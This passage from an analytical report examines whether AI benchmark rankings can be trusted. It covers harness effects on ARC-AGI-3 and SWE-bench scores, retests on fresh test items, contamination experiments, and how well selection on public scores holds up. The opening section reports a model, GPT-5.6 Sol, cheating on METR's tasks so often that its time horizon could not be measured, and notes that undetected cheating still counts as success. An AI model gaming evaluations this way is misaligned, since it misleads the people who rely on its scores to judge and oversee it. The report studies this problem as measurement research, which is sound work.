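| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for an estimate this high. The 24-fold range also exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because the horizon is estimated by fitting a curve to the results, and a few long tasks can change that estimate a lot.

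The model's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, it would presumably be far ahead of both. A lenient rule would therefore have ranked first the model whose score had the largest error, much like the inflated candidate in the previous section's example. This is good evidence that error at the top can be very large, but it is only one model, and METR's standard rule removes the cheating that METR detects, though undetected cheating still counts as success.

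### How the harness changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules they have to discover by playing. In September 2026 its operator, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

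The gap is widest at low reasoning effort, where the model scored 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the Provider Adapter. Its settings also rank differently on the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, maximum effort did best, and the no-reasoning setting beat low effort by 18 points. On the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored within about three points of each other, with high effort first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar change for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July.

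The two scores measure different true values, so neither is simply wrong. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a customer could get with OpenAI's own tools. The error comes from comparing scores across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra still led, but by 55 points instead of 92. The same mismatch could easily reverse the order of two closer models.

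Coding benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an analysis by Epoch AI in which the choice of harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both differences are larger than the gap between the first and last agents in the table of stricter tests above. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates each model's average performance across harnesses, and the resulting ranks differ from those based on raw scores. The average is the better measure for choosing a model, but choosing a finished product requires comparing the combinations of model and harness on sale.

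Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own standardised runs. Most of them agreed closely, and systematic overstatement appeared to be rare. This is evidence that developers don't routinely choose settings that inflate their scores, at least on a simple question-and-answer test. It doesn't rule out contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers would do well in both runs.

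### Retests on new items

The most direct check on a ranking is to repeat the test with new items. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. The accuracy of image-recognition models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a gain on the old test generally came with a slightly larger gain on the new one. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

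Both results are strong evidence that heavy use of a benchmark doesn't soon make it useless. The ImageNet error was large, but the models shared nearly all of it. However, an image classifier can do little except give a label. It can't search the internet for the answer or read the scorer's code, so its errors have less room to become extreme than a modern agent's.

Retests of language models give mixed results. In *FlavourBench* (2026), a benchmark about cooking, 27 models answered two separate sets of questions. The scores correlated at 0.89 and the ranks at 0.80. If the errors on the two sets are independent, a correlation of 0.89 means the error variance is only 12% of the variance in ability. But both sets use the same scoring method, so a flaw in that method would not show up in the comparison. Close competitors were also hard to separate. Even with all 534 questions, only 101 of the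 351 pairs of models differed reliably.

Contests for AI agents have produced less stable rankings. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public and hidden scores for agents that handle industrial equipment. The rank correlation was 0.62 for planning and −0.13 for execution. The paper concludes that public execution scores are almost useless for predicting hidden ones, but there were too few teams to support that. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) puts the 95% interval for execution at −0.64 to 0.45, assuming 13 teams, so the public ranking could still be moderately useful. It also reports a planning correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, whereas the contest paper's correlation of 0.62 and its significance level are consistent with about 11 teams. Either way, there is too little data to tell whether rankings in such contests are stable.

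*SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) describes a contest on understanding films, with stricter safeguards against leaks. The organisers built the private test from films released during the contest, so no model could have seen them in training. The rankings of the 22 teams shifted substantially on this test. Contamination need not explain the whole shift, because the new films may also be harder or different in other ways.

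Choosing the entry with the best public score can go wrong even among one contestant's entries. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a researcher who benchmarked several systems in a Kaggle contest. The system with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private test, among the worst of the group. Another with a middling public score had the best private score, 0.860. This is an example of error among the top scorers, but the researcher reported it because it was striking, and a single case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

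*CoEval* (2026) shows that memorisation can reverse a ranking. The researchers trained a small open model, with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, ahead of the much stronger GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. Because the researchers created this contamination on purpose, the experiment does not estimate how common or severe contamination is on real leaderboards.

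Rankings can also change because some models have had more training on a type of question than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings disagreed when the researchers tested the models directly, and agreed much better after the researchers adapted every model to the task. Where two rankings already agreed, they still agreed after adaptation. So part of the disagreement came from differences in familiarity with the task, which a buyer could partly make up for by adapting the chosen model.

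All of these retests replace one set of test items with another. They provide little evidence about whether a higher score leads to better results in users' work, where the requirements may be vague and nobody has written a test. A ranking that holds up in every retest can therefore still place the wrong system first for a particular job.

### The missing measurement

A rank correlation also covers all the candidates, but a developer usually wants only the winner. In the previous section's example of rare inflation, comparing more candidates could produce a worse winner even though scores tracked skill closely overall. To detect this failure, researchers have to measure the true value of the selected candidates as selection gets stricter.

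Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, come closest. They studied software that repeatedly asks a language model to revise a program and uses the scores to guide further revisions. Each run had 100 rounds. For ten programming contest problems, they rescored each program that had set a new best public score, using the contest's private tests. This gave 30 run-problem pairs across four search systems.

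Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. Strong selection on the public score thus made at least one program much worse than an earlier version. But 30 combinations are too few to show where true value typically peaks. Pelleriti and colleagues also tested repeated revision, so their results don't apply directly to choosing among finished systems.

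No published study of whole AI systems appears to have both tracked true value as selection on a benchmark increases and estimated the tail of the benchmark's error. Gui and colleagues could track true value for single answers, including the Python programs on which some reward models failed, because they knew which answers were correct. Ordinary leaderboards have too few agents to estimate the shape of the tail. The top tenth of a 30-agent leaderboard, for example, is three agents.

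Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The difference between the two scores would give a rough estimate of each system's error, and readers could see whether the error was larger for the highest-ranked systems. However, the cleaner subset would still share some of the benchmark's faults.

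A developer could run a fuller study on variants that are easy to produce, such as 1,000 different prompts for one model. The developer would rank them by benchmark score, take 50 from each of several levels of the ranking, plus 50 at random for the baseline, and have people judge 100 pieces of real work from each variant. If each variant were given different work, the average for a level would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect most declines that matter. The standard error for a single variant would be about 5 points, so the study could detect errors of 20 points or more but not small ones. The main obstacle is cost, since four levels and the baseline would require 25,000 human judgements.
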